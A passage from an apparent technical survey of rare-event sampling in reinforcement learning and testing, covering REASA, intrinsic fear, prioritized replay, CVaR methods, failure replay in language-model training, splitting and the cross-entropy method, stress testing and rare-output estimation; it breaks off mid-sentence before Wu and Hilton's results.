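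REASA needs the true probability ε, the set of states that count as rare events, and a simulator in which it can change how often those events occur. It does not need f or g. An earlier algorithm, ASA, adjusts the probability of every transition separately, so it needs all the transition probabilities.

The agent's action must not affect the probability of the rare event. The original shortcut example does not quite meet this condition when the agent is choosing between taking the shortcut and waiting, because that choice affects the probability of a crash. The example does meet it if the rare event is ice, which forms with probability 0.001 whatever the agent does and causes a crash only if the agent takes the shortcut.

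Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values under standard conditions, then tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems with ten normal states and one rare state. The rare state had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of about 10,000. They gave ordinary TD learning 2,300 transitions for every one that REASA received, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. REASA still estimated the values more accurately and performed almost exactly as well as ASA.

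Their larger test used a communications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in four years, for roughly twelve hours. The fixed policy connected the cities with only nine links, so any failure cut the network in two and led to large penalties for undelivered traffic. REASA raised the simulated failure rate to about once in 54 days per link. Its value estimate converged quickly, while the estimate from ordinary TD learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure. Faster convergence matters because each training episode simulated ten years of traffic, day by day.

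### From evaluating a policy to improving it

REASA estimates how good a policy is, but the goal is usually to find a better one. In the thesis, Frank combined REASA with SARSA, a standard algorithm that improves its policy as it learns, and had the agent build the network from scratch. The combination did not outperform ordinary SARSA, so missed failures were evidently not the only obstacle. Frank says exploration was challenging because there were so many possible links, and the agent also tended to keep building after it had a good network.

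*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) had more success on a different problem. A mobile user sends computing jobs to a nearby server, and the network operator decides where to run the service as the user moves. Servers fail with probability 0.01 per time step. The operator can pay to keep a backup on another server. A failure without a backup costs 4,000 in the smaller experiment and 15,000 in a larger one.

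Their algorithm, ImRE, applies REASA's weights to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[w(r + γ max Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the next actions b. Because failures do not depend on the operator's decisions, ImRE can keep one failure rate per state instead of one per state and action. With nine servers, that means 360 rates instead of 32,400. Siew and colleagues prove that ImRE converges to the optimal policy. The weights make this possible, since a simulated probability times its weight always equals the true probability, even while the failure rate is changing.

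In one state of the nine-server problem, a version of the algorithm assigned a value of −75.2 to running the service without a backup, −81.2 to a backup on the same server, which would fail at the same time, and −15.1 to a backup on a different server. Siew and colleagues also trained ordinary Q-learning with failures at their natural rate. Their own agents had lower average costs than ordinary Q-learning and much lower costs during failures, but higher storage costs when nothing went wrong.

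The comparison mainly shows how fast the algorithms learn. A failure rate of 1% is not very low, and ordinary Q-learning also converges to the optimal policy with enough training. Siew and colleagues report that the ordinary agents had learned only a uniform or random policy and moved the service around frequently, so too little training may explain much of their extra cost.

### Weights over long horizons

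A rollout's weight is the product of the weights of its chance events, so it can become enormous when there are many of them. Suppose an agent drives for 100 steps with a 0.001 probability of crashing at each step. In reality, 90% of such drives end safely. If the simulator raises the probability to 0.1 per step, only one drive in about 37,600 ends safely, and that drive has a weight of about 34,000. A planner's thousand rollouts would probably all end in crashes, so it would ignore the usual outcome instead of the rare one. Raising the probability only to 0.01 works much better, because 37% of the drives then end safely, each with a weight of about 2.5.

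The performance guarantee for IS-DESPOT has the same weakness. Its error term is proportional to the largest possible weight for one step, raised to the power of the search depth. With a largest weight of 1.998, as in the half-and-half version of the shortcut, a search depth of 20 multiplies the error term by more than a million.

TD learning is one way to avoid the problem, because in its simplest form each update covers a single step and needs only one weight. Versions that pass corrections back over many steps multiply the weights again.

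A newer approach gives each state a single weight, regardless of how the system reached it. In *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, Zhao and Chen (2025) applied it to jobs that wait for two servers in turn, to estimate the long-run probability that the total number of waiting jobs exceeds some limit. The standard method makes jobs arrive faster than the servers can handle them, then multiplies the weights of all the steps until the number of waiting jobs reaches the limit. The product is huge for some of the many sequences that reach the limit. The standard method's typical error was 57% of the true probability for an event with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 324% for one with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹².

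Zhao and Chen instead weight each state by how often the real system visits it divided by how often the altered system does. This ratio is usually unknown, so they train a neural network to estimate it from pairs of successive states. With the same amount of simulated data, the errors stayed between 19% and 47%. The method is sensitive to the training setup, and the network did not learn the correct ratio when they left out one component of the loss function. They estimated probabilities in a system with known rules, so their results do not yet show that a planner would choose better actions with these weights.

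### Dangers that nobody thought to sample

Importance sampling can make an agent more likely to miss a danger that its designer overlooked. Suppose ice causes one crash in twenty on the shortcut and brake failure causes the rest, but the designer knows only about the ice. The simulator includes both causes, and the designer makes it produce an icy crash in half of all rollouts. Everything else, including brake failure, then occurs half as often as it naturally would. The chance that brake failure never appears in a thousand rollouts rises from 39% to 62%. When it never appears, the planner values the shortcut at about +0.5 and takes it. The error estimated from the spread of the weighted returns is only about 0.05, so the value also looks reliable.

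If the designer's distribution gives brake failure zero probability, more rollouts cannot correct the estimate. A safer design draws a large share of its samples from the natural distribution, so that dangers the designer overlooked remain almost as likely to appear as before.

The learned distributions in IS-DESPOT depend less on a designer's guesses, but they were learned from 50,000 practice runs that used natural sampling. An event that occurs in one run in a thousand appears about fifty times in those runs, but one that occurs in one run in a million has a 95% chance of not appearing at all, in which case the learned distribution won't favour it. In effect, the planner does its natural sampling in advance, when there is time for much more of it. Luo and colleagues note that this takes a realistic simulator, a great deal of computing time and hand-picked features. They propose repeating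 the process, using the distribution learned in each round for the next round's practice runs. Engineers who test finished systems already search for good sampling distributions in rounds like these, for example with the cross-entropy method.

The weights also depend on the true probabilities. If a designer gives REASA too low a crash probability, the algorithm can overvalue the shortcut even after simulating thousands of crashes, just as an agent with a flawed world model can. Frank and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the probability from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice. The agent would have to go back to natural sampling and wait for real crashes to measure it.

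## Training on failures more often than they occur

An agent that has learned from its crashes stops taking the shortcut, so it rarely crashes again and its new data contains few failures. If it trains only on recent experience, the old crashes drop out of its data, its estimate of the shortcut's value can drift upwards, and it may start crashing again. Developers try to prevent this by training on failures more often than they occur. Importance sampling corrects for the extra failures by giving them less weight, but many training methods make no such correction, so their agents overestimate the danger.

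### How agents forget a danger

DQN, the Atari agent, stores its latest million transitions in a *replay memory* and trains on random batches of 32. If an agent with such a memory takes the shortcut every time, the memory holds about a thousand crashes. Suppose the agent then learns to wait, but still picks one of the two actions at random 1% of the time. After a million more attempts, the memory holds about five crashes, and only one batch in 6,250 contains a crash.

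An agent that kept its estimates in a table would still remember the danger, because training on other actions would not change the entry for the shortcut. In a neural network, the estimates for waiting and for the shortcut depend on the same weights, so training on one can also change the other. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting*.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated the cycle in a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it switched to always moving right and fell off again. Lipton and colleagues point out that a larger penalty does not solve the problem, because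 the penalty is lost when the falls drop out of memory. Keeping all past experience does not solve it either, because the falls become a shrinking share of the data.

### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to recognize danger before it is too late to escape:

1. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is the "fear radius". Other states go into a safe buffer.
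2. The second network, the fear model, trains on batches drawn half from each buffer. It learns to predict the probability F(s) that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe.
3. The agent trains as usual, except that its target for each action becomes r + max Q(s′, b) − λF(s′), where λ is a "fear factor" that the designer chooses.

Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep all of them, so the fear model always has examples.

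In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a radius of 5 sometimes failed because the warning came too late for the agent to keep the pole up. A radius of 20 worked much better.

The Atari results were more mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three games tested, and reduced catastrophes in Asteroids but not in Seaquest. The largest improvement was in Freeway, but ordinary DQN never scored a point there in the time allowed, so that result shows faster learning but little about forgetting.

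Simply replaying the catastrophic states more often did no better than ordinary DQN. Like the short radius in Cart-Pole, this probably failed because the agent needs to learn about the states from which it can still escape. The original shortcut has no such states, because the crash happens in one step. Intrinsic fear would only add λ to the penalty there, raising it from 10,000 to 10,040.

Drawing half of each batch from the danger buffer also makes the fear model overestimate danger. In the version of the shortcut with a skid and a spin before the crash, a thousand trips include about 100 skids, ten spins and one crash. With a fear radius of 2, the fear model would rate the danger of a skid at about 85%, although only 1% of skids end in a crash.

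Lipton and colleagues prove that intrinsic fear reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, the average loss per step is at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.04. With ε = 0.025, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing. The method therefore suits dangers that a good agent can stay well away from, and is less suitable for driving on a road where every driver occasionally skids.

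### The effect of uncorrected oversampling

If a training program shows an agent each crash on the shortcut k times as often as each safe passage, and does not correct for this, the agent chooses between the shortcut and waiting as if the penalty were k times larger. With the original penalty of 10,000, oversampling doesn't change the correct choice, which is to wait. With a penalty below 999, the shortcut is worth taking, but the agent wrongly refuses it if k times the penalty exceeds 999.

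| Crash penalty | True value of the shortcut | Oversampling factor above which the agent refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.989 | 100 |
| 100 | +0.899 | 10 |
| 500 | +0.499 | 2 |
| 900 | +0.099 | 1.1 |

More training does not remove this error because the agent accurately learns the odds in its altered data. A program with equal numbers of crashes and safe passages has a factor of 999, so its agent refuses the shortcut for any penalty above 1. In such a program, the factor is determined by the failure's rarity, so a failure with a probability of one in ten would get a factor of only 9, even if it did far more damage.

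### Prioritized replay

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, let the agent's own errors decide what to replay. The memory stores the same transitions as before, along with the size of the latest TD error for each, meaning the gap between the agent's estimate and its target. The program draws transition i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α,

where pᵢ is the size of the error plus a small constant. An exponent α of 0 gives uniform replay, and a higher α concentrates replay on surprising transitions. New transitions get the highest priority so far, which makes the program likely to replay a new crash soon.

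To correct the bias, the program multiplies each update by the weight

wᵢ = (1/(N × P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions. At β = 1, the correction is complete. Schaul and colleagues start with a lower β and raise it to 1 by the end of training. They reason that a small bias matters little early on, when the policy is changing anyway. In the version described here they used α = 0.6 and a starting β of 0.4.

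The remaining bias can be calculated for a shortcut with a penalty of 100, whose true value is +0.899. When the estimate equals that value, the error for a crash is about a thousand times the error for a safe passage, so with α = 0.6 the program replays each crash about 63 times as often as each safe passage. Without weights, the estimate settles at −0.33 and the agent wrongly waits, as it would for any penalty between about 75 and 999. With β = 0.4, the estimate settles at +0.37 and the agent wrongly waits only once the penalty reaches about 160, while with β = 1 it never wrongly waits.

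These figures assume that rewards and errors are not clipped. Schaul and colleagues clipped both in their Atari tests, and replaying a crash more often does not restore the part of its penalty that clipping removed.

Crashes also keep a high priority after the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Even an agent that knows the exact odds gets a large TD error from every crash, because it predicts the average outcome and a crash is far worse than that. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the TD error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. A second version of their method bases priority on each error's rank instead of its size, which limits the influence of extreme values.

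Prioritized replay improved DQN's results on 41 of 49 Atari games. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, recounts that the median score rose from 48% to 106% on a scale where 100% is human performance, but adds that uniform replay has since done better in some settings. The gain was in general learning speed, not specifically in avoiding rare disasters. Prioritized replay can repeat a crash only if the agent has already had one. If the memory keeps only the latest transitions, prioritized replay delays forgetting the crash but doesn't prevent it.

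### Separate buffers for failures

A developer can also store failures separately, so that new successes do not push them out. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) recommends keeping separate safe and unsafe buffers for this reason, and sampling extra from the unsafe one. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), the developers put 1,000 labelled examples in the memory before training a simulated car to avoid traps. This reduced failures for every method tested. It also gives the agent examples to learn from before it has failed.

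*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses two buffers to train a network that predicts whether the agent will stay safe over the next few steps. The buffers are meant to prevent the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues found. The unsafe buffer is expected to reduce missed dangers and keep the predicted probabilities accurate.

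If half the training examples are failures but the real rate is one in a thousand, a network with no other information will predict a 50% chance of failure. A developer who knows both rates can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 999. Uncorrected predictions can still rank situations by danger, but an agent that uses them as probabilities will be far too cautious.

### Hard starts and hard environments

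A simulator that can start episodes in any state can start many of them near danger. In the staged version of the shortcut, a hundred episodes that start in a spin include about ten crashes, while a hundred ordinary trips will probably include none. Starting there changes how often the agent encounters a spin but not what follows one, so a TD agent with a separate value for each state still learns the right value for a spin, −999.1, without any correction. Only averages over whole episodes become misleading. If half the episodes start in a spin, the average return is about −504, while an ordinary trip has an expected return of −9.001.

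Changing the environment can do more harm, depending on what the agent can see. Suppose the simulator puts ice on the shortcut in half of all episodes, although ice really forms in only one in a thousand. If the agent can see the ice, it learns separate values for icy and clear roads, and the extra ice only gives it more practice. Otherwise, it learns that taking the shortcut leads to a crash half the time. With a crash penalty of 100, it values the shortcut at −49.5 instead of +0.899.

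*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) studies this error in programs that choose an agent's training environments. Such a program may look for environments where the agent does badly or still has much to learn. A program designed only to lower the agent's return would put ice on the shortcut every time, and the agent would learn to avoid the shortcut however small the penalty.

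The paper's method, SAMPLR, still chooses the environments that teach the agent most, but trains it on fictitious transitions that follow the true odds of whatever the agent cannot see. In the paper's tests, its agents outperformed agents trained without the correction. The method requires the true odds and a simulator that can be set to any configuration.

### Oversampling as deliberate caution

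A designer may want an agent to overestimate danger as a safety margin against a flawed simulator. If the simulator understates the crash probability by a factor of ten, an agent trained on crashes ten times as often as the simulator produces them will still choose about right. If the simulator is accurate and the penalty is 100, that agent forgoes 0.899 points on each trip.

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, use biased replay to train an agent on bad outcomes more often than they occur. They prove that if the replay probabilities approach fixed values, a Q-learning agent converges to the correct values for an altered environment, where the replayed outcomes are more common than in the real one. Their safety scheme mostly replays actions with highly variable rewards, and mostly the worst outcomes of those actions.

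In the first test, the shortest route across a grid included moves with a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Ordinary Q-learning took this route, which had the highest expected return, while the agent with biased replay took a detour. In the second test, an agent walked along a cliff and slipped in a random direction on 10% of its moves. The agent with biased replay kept farther from the edge. Two older risk-averse methods each learned a safe route in only one of the two grids.

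The bad outcomes in these tests were fairly common. With Szlak and Shamir's settings, half the updates come from memory, and nearly every replayed outcome of the shortcut would be a crash. By their formula, the crash would have a probability of about 50% in the altered environment whether its real probability was one in a thousand or one in a million, so the agent would be almost equally cautious in both cases.

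This is the reverse of implicit probability discounting, because the agent behaves as if the crash were more likely than it is. Again, no stated rule requires this. A designer who wants a cautious agent can make the caution easier to inspect by openly raising the penalty or by capping the probability of failure. Brázdil and colleagues' planner updates such a cap as it acts. If the cap is 0.6 and the first action has a 50% chance of failure, an agent that survives may accept a further risk of at most 0.2, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Siew and colleagues instead handle the odds and the caution separately. They correct for the extra server failures during training, then use a separate algorithm to adjust decisions to each user's risk tolerance without retraining the agent.

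### Training on the worst returns

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of returns, is an explicit measure of caution. For the shortcut with a penalty of 100, the worst 5% of returns consist of the 0.1% that are crashes and another 4.9% that are safe passages. Crashes therefore make up 2% of this group, and the CVaR is

0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 1 = −1.02.

An agent that maximizes CVaR at this level waits, even though the shortcut's average return is +0.899. This is deliberate, because its designer chose to score actions by their worst 5% of returns.

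Maximizing CVaR does not solve the sampling problem. The usual policy-gradient method runs N episodes and uses only the αN with the lowest returns. In a batch of 400, that is 20 episodes for α = 0.05 and four for α = 0.01. If half of the 400 episodes take the shortcut and half wait, 82% of batches contain no crash. In those batches, the 20 lowest returns are all zeros from waiting. The method subtracts the α-quantile, which is the highest return in the worst group, from each return, so every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the batch.

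*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem, "blindness to success". In its example, an agent in a maze can take a short or a long route to a target worth 16 points. Each step loses a point, up to a total of 32. On the short route, the agent has a 20% chance of meeting a guard, who takes 32 points on average. The short route has the better average return, but the long route has the better CVaR at 5%.

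The standard CVaR method never learned the long route. During training, the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes went well, so none fell in the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent spent the worst episodes wandering without reaching the guard or the target. These episodes all had a return of −32, so the agent learned nothing from them either. Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches make this worse. If 25% of returns are tied at the bottom, a method that uses the worst 5% of batches of 400 has less than one chance in ten million of escaping within a million training steps.

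Their algorithm, CeSoR, makes two changes:

- It starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst α, reaching it after 80% of training. This lets the agent see its successes.
- It samples harder conditions more often, such as a guard who is present more often or demands more. It finds these conditions by the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards conditions that led to bad returns. Importance weights correct for the shift, and 20% of episodes still use the original distribution in case the dangerous conditions change.

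Both changes were necessary in the maze. The agent learned the short route with only the first change, and still failed to learn from successful episodes with only the second. If a program could sample exactly from the worst fraction α of returns, the variance of the gradient would fall by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. That would make up for all the episodes the standard method discards.

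In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that had a 0.002 probability of braking hard at each of 20 decisions, so it braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's average penalty over the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the other methods', and it avoided the rare accidents that an ordinary policy-gradient agent had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the ordinary agent even on CVaR. In a third task, the agents assigned servers to user requests that occasionally surged. The standard CVaR agent always ran eight servers, whereas CeSoR normally ran five and added more during a surge.

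CeSoR does not fully correct for its oversampling, because Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. Conditions that the program samples 100 times too often should have a weight of 0.01, but they get 0.2 and so count 20 times too much. The method also needs a simulator whose conditions the designer can vary, and the designer has to choose which ones to vary.

Later work has tried to use the discarded episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but reduces any return above a cap to the cap. With a cap of 0, taking the shortcut safely counts as 0 and crashing still counts as −100, so waiting is better. The agent still has to sample a crash to learn this. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) observes that researchers often overlook the vanishing gradient because they assume continuous rewards, which rule out large groups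 of tied returns.

### Failure replay in language-model training

Language models can also lose abilities as they train. In GRPO, a question stops affecting training once the model always answers it correctly, but updates from other questions can still make the model worse at it. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked mastered questions during training and found at least one wrong answer in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%).

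Some of these questions were probably never mastered. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting all eight answers to a question right, and will usually make a mistake at the next check. Qin and colleagues found better evidence of real forgetting in a controlled comparison. They started from the same model and reviewed the same questions either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the further the model's performance on those questions fell behind its performance with immediate review.

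ReMind puts a quarter of newly mastered questions in a queue. Every fifth step, up to 10% of the batch comes from the queue, so these reviews make up about 2% of training. Questions that the model still answers perfectly leave the queue, and the others go to the back. ReMind raised GRPO's average score on eight tests of reasoning about images from 60.25 to 64.06. Raising reviews to 4% or 10% of training brought no further gain.

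Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. They attribute this to training the model on its own current output. Such training may help preserve general abilities, but failures the model has learned to avoid also stop appearing in its training data.

Fatemi chooses questions by the priority p(1 − p), where p is the share of the model's answers that were right. The priority is highest when the model is right half the time. This resembles choosing where an episode starts, because it changes how often the model is given each question without changing its chance of answering correctly. It also gives very low priority to questions that the model rarely gets wrong. A question it gets wrong once in a thousand attempts has a priority of about 0.001, compared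 with 0.25 for one it gets wrong half the time. If the model answers the first question eight times, all eight answers will be right 99.2% of the time, and the program will then move the question to a pool of solved ones. Every ten steps, the program retests one question from that pool and three from a pool of unsolved ones.

In a small trial with 1,000 mathematics problems, this method almost always scored higher than random selection over 250 training steps. Fatemi describes the trial as a proof of concept.

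Several other recent methods store failures directly:

- *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025) trains a model that reasons about images and keeps its worst line of reasoning for each question, if the score is low enough. Only newer failures on the same question can push an old one out, so a long run of successes does not erase it.
- *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) improves an agent by editing its written instructions and draws a fixed share of each batch from tasks it has failed. A task leaves the buffer after a set number of passes in a row, so one that fails only once in a thousand attempts would soon leave. Tasks that keep failing also leave, in case they are impossible.
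- *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts prioritized replay and its correction weights to language models.

Repeating rare examples does not always make a model learn from them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined questions that a model rarely answers correctly and does not improve on. The experiment replayed stored correct answers so that every question had the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the hard questions still lagged behind. The result concerns rare successes rather than rare failures, but it agrees with what Lipton and colleagues found when they replayed catastrophes without marking the danger zone around them.

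## Rare-event simulation for testing finished systems

A finished agent needs to be tested for how often it fails when events occur with their real probabilities, whatever probabilities were used in training. Running it many times and counting the failures usually gives zero, because a good system fails so rarely. *Rare-event simulation* makes failures common in a simulator, then estimates how often they would really happen.

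### How many tests a low failure rate needs

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million runs. A system that meets this target can still fail the test. If it fails once in two million runs on average, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million. With only one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to reach the same confidence. If the engineers fix the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

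Corso and colleagues note that failure probabilities in safety-critical systems can be as low as 10⁻⁹, which would take about 10¹¹ runs to measure to within 10%.

### Splitting

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of commoner ones. Kim and colleagues used it inside a search tree, but a tester can also use it to measure a failure rate:

1. Run the simulator N times and score each run by how close it came to failure, for example by the smallest gap between the car and any other vehicle.
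2. Set a level that a fixed share of the runs reached, such as the closest 10%.
3. Discard the other runs and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Restart each copy from the moment it reached the level, with new random events.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level is failure itself, then multiply the shares.

The multiplication works because a run has to pass every level on its way to failure:

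P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level before it).

Suppose there are six levels, the sixth is a collision, and a tenth of the runs at each level go on to the next. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, about 100 succeed at each level, and multiplying the six success rates gives an estimate with a relative error of about 24%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to be as accurate, instead of 6,000. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because copies of the same run resemble each other and the calculation treats them as independent.

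When a simulator cannot restart in the middle of a run, the tester can treat each run as a list of random numbers and make a slightly changed copy of that list. An acceptance rule rejects any change that takes the run back below the level and keeps the remaining runs in the proportions the simulator would naturally produce.

Splitting depends on a score that rises before the failure occurs. If half of all collisions come from a sudden steering fault on a clear road, the score gives no warning of them, and the first thousand runs will almost certainly not include such a fault. The tester will then estimate about half the true collision probability. Repeating the procedure would usually give the same answer, so the error would be hard to notice.

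### The cross-entropy method

Importance sampling needs a distribution that produces many failures, and the *cross-entropy method* finds one over several rounds. In each round, the tester draws a batch of runs from the current sampling distribution and ranks them by severity. The tester treats the worst share, often 10%, as failures, even if none of them is a real failure, and refits the sampling distribution to those runs using importance weights. The severity cutoff for the worst share stops rising once that share consists of real failures.

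Suppose a gust of wind makes a drone fall if its strength exceeds 5, and the strengths follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of a fall is about 2.9 in ten million. If the tester keeps the width of the curve fixed, refitting only moves its centre to the weighted average of the worst gusts. With large batches, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Centre of the curve | Level for the worst gusts | New centre |
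|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5 (a real fall) | 5.2 |

More than half of the gusts drawn from the final curve make the drone fall. A thousand gusts from this curve, correctly weighted, estimate the probability of a fall with a relative error of about 7.5%. Plain sampling would need about 600 million gusts to reach the same accuracy. Engineers also use similar methods to speed up simulated road tests of automated cars.

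A single bell curve fits badly when a system can fail in two separate ways. If the curve covers only one of them, the estimate leaves out the other.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing*, a method by Ritchie Lee and colleagues, trains a second agent to make the first one fail. The second agent controls the chance events in the simulator. In one driving test that Corso and colleagues describe, it controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Training goes like this:

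1. At each step, the second agent picks the chance events and receives the logarithm of their natural probability as its reward. Improbable events therefore cost it more.
2. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the first agent came close to failing.
3. It improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and repeats.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most probable one earns the highest return. The second agent loses 9.2 points for a failure that takes one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It loses only 6.9 points for a failure that takes three events with a probability of 1 in 10 each, so that failure earns it a higher return. Without this penalty, the search might find only absurd failures, such as a pedestrian who keeps swerving to stay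 in front of the car.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Engineers can study a failure found by a search and fix its cause without knowing how probable the failure is. The failure rate, however, is the total probability of all runs that end in failure, and even the most likely of these may contribute almost nothing to it.

A rare event can be far more probable than any single path that produces it. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020) includes an example from physics, in which a walker moves one step up or down with equal probability. The rare event is a walk that ends at its starting height without ever going below it. For walks of 100 steps, this happens about once in 640 attempts, but each particular walk has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A search could find one such walk and calculate its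 probability correctly without showing that the event is fairly common.

Rose and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a deterministic policy, which would produce only the runs with the greatest weight. They instead train a sampler to produce each rare run in proportion to its weight, by penalizing the difference between its distribution and the target distribution. Such a sampler can help estimate the rate of the rare event.

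An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence of safety. Perhaps there are no failures, or perhaps the second agent got stuck before reaching one.

### Failure search in trained agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the 2018 paper that criticized plain Monte Carlo testing, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues tried both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. A finished agent that almost never fails provides few failures to learn from, so they trained a network on the failures of weaker versions of the agent to predict which situations were dangerous. They tested the finished agent mainly in those situations and used importance weights to recover the true failure rate. In simulated driving and the control of a humanoid body, this was orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as the weaker versions,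 which seems likely for many faults but not for one that appears only late in training.

Uesato and colleagues chose a small set of conditions that stayed fixed during a run. Corso and colleagues extended the cross-entropy method to disturbances that occur at every step. Their sampling distribution is a policy that observes the current state and picks the next disturbance. A run's weight depends only on the disturbances because the simulator's other transition probabilities cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know them.

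The test system was a controller meant to keep a pendulum upright for 20 steps while random torques push it. It failed in about 2.5 runs out of 100,000 with five possible torques, and in about 2.0 when the torques varied continuously. Each method had 50,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would produce only one or two failures on average. The table gives each method's error as a share of the true failure rate, averaged over ten repetitions.

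| Method | Five torques | Continuous torques |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, ignoring the state | 51% | 52% |
| Policy-gradient version, one sampler | 22% | 51% |
| Policy-gradient version, two samplers | 18% | 10% |
| Policy-gradient version, four samplers | 11% | 14% |

The pendulum can fall left or right. With continuous torques, a single sampler tended to discover only one side, so it underestimated the rate by 51%. The estimates barely varied between repetitions, so a tester who judged them by consistency would have trusted them. Two samplers each specialized in one side. A second algorithm, based on learned values, did worse, with errors of at least 30%. Both of its samplers tried to cover both sides, probably because they shared a replay memory.

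The best results are about as accurate as this experiment could measure, because the reference failure rates themselves have an error of 9 or 10%. Corso and colleagues estimated those rates from five million plain runs, which contain only about 100 to 130 failures. They also report that both algorithms failed when there were many disturbances to choose at once. Longer runs would add the problem of multiplied weights, which Zhao and Chen avoided in their queues by using a single weight per state.

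### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because users send far more inputs than anyone can test. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a deliberately simple version in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a model's next token would be one particular target when inputs were drawn at random from a known distribution. The model used greedy decoding, so each input always gave the same output and only the input was random.

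The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, pieces of Python code and random English words. The tokens in each input were independent of one another. Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind gave the true probabilities. The tests covered up to 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method had only about 65,500 model runs. A plain random sample of that size misses even the most common of these targets more than half the time.

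Two of their methods use importance sampling. The first makes a token more likely at a given position if it tends to raise the target's score:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(effect on the score / T),

where the constant T controls how strongly the method favours such tokens. At T = 1, a token that raises the score by 5 and naturally appears 0.1% of the time would appear about 13% of the time. This method treats each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

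The other two methods work without finding an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton call this approach *activation extrapolation*, after activations, the numbers a network computes internally. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap would close. The other splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This makes about 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,500 inputs.

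Suppose a crash needs both a slippery road and late braking, and each occurs independently in one drive out of 10,000. A sample of 65,500 drives probably contains no drive with both, but about six or seven with each. Recombining the sample by pairing every road with every braking time gives an estimate close to the true probability of 10⁻⁸. If drivers brake earlier on slippery roads, the estimate is too high.

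Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The average losses were:

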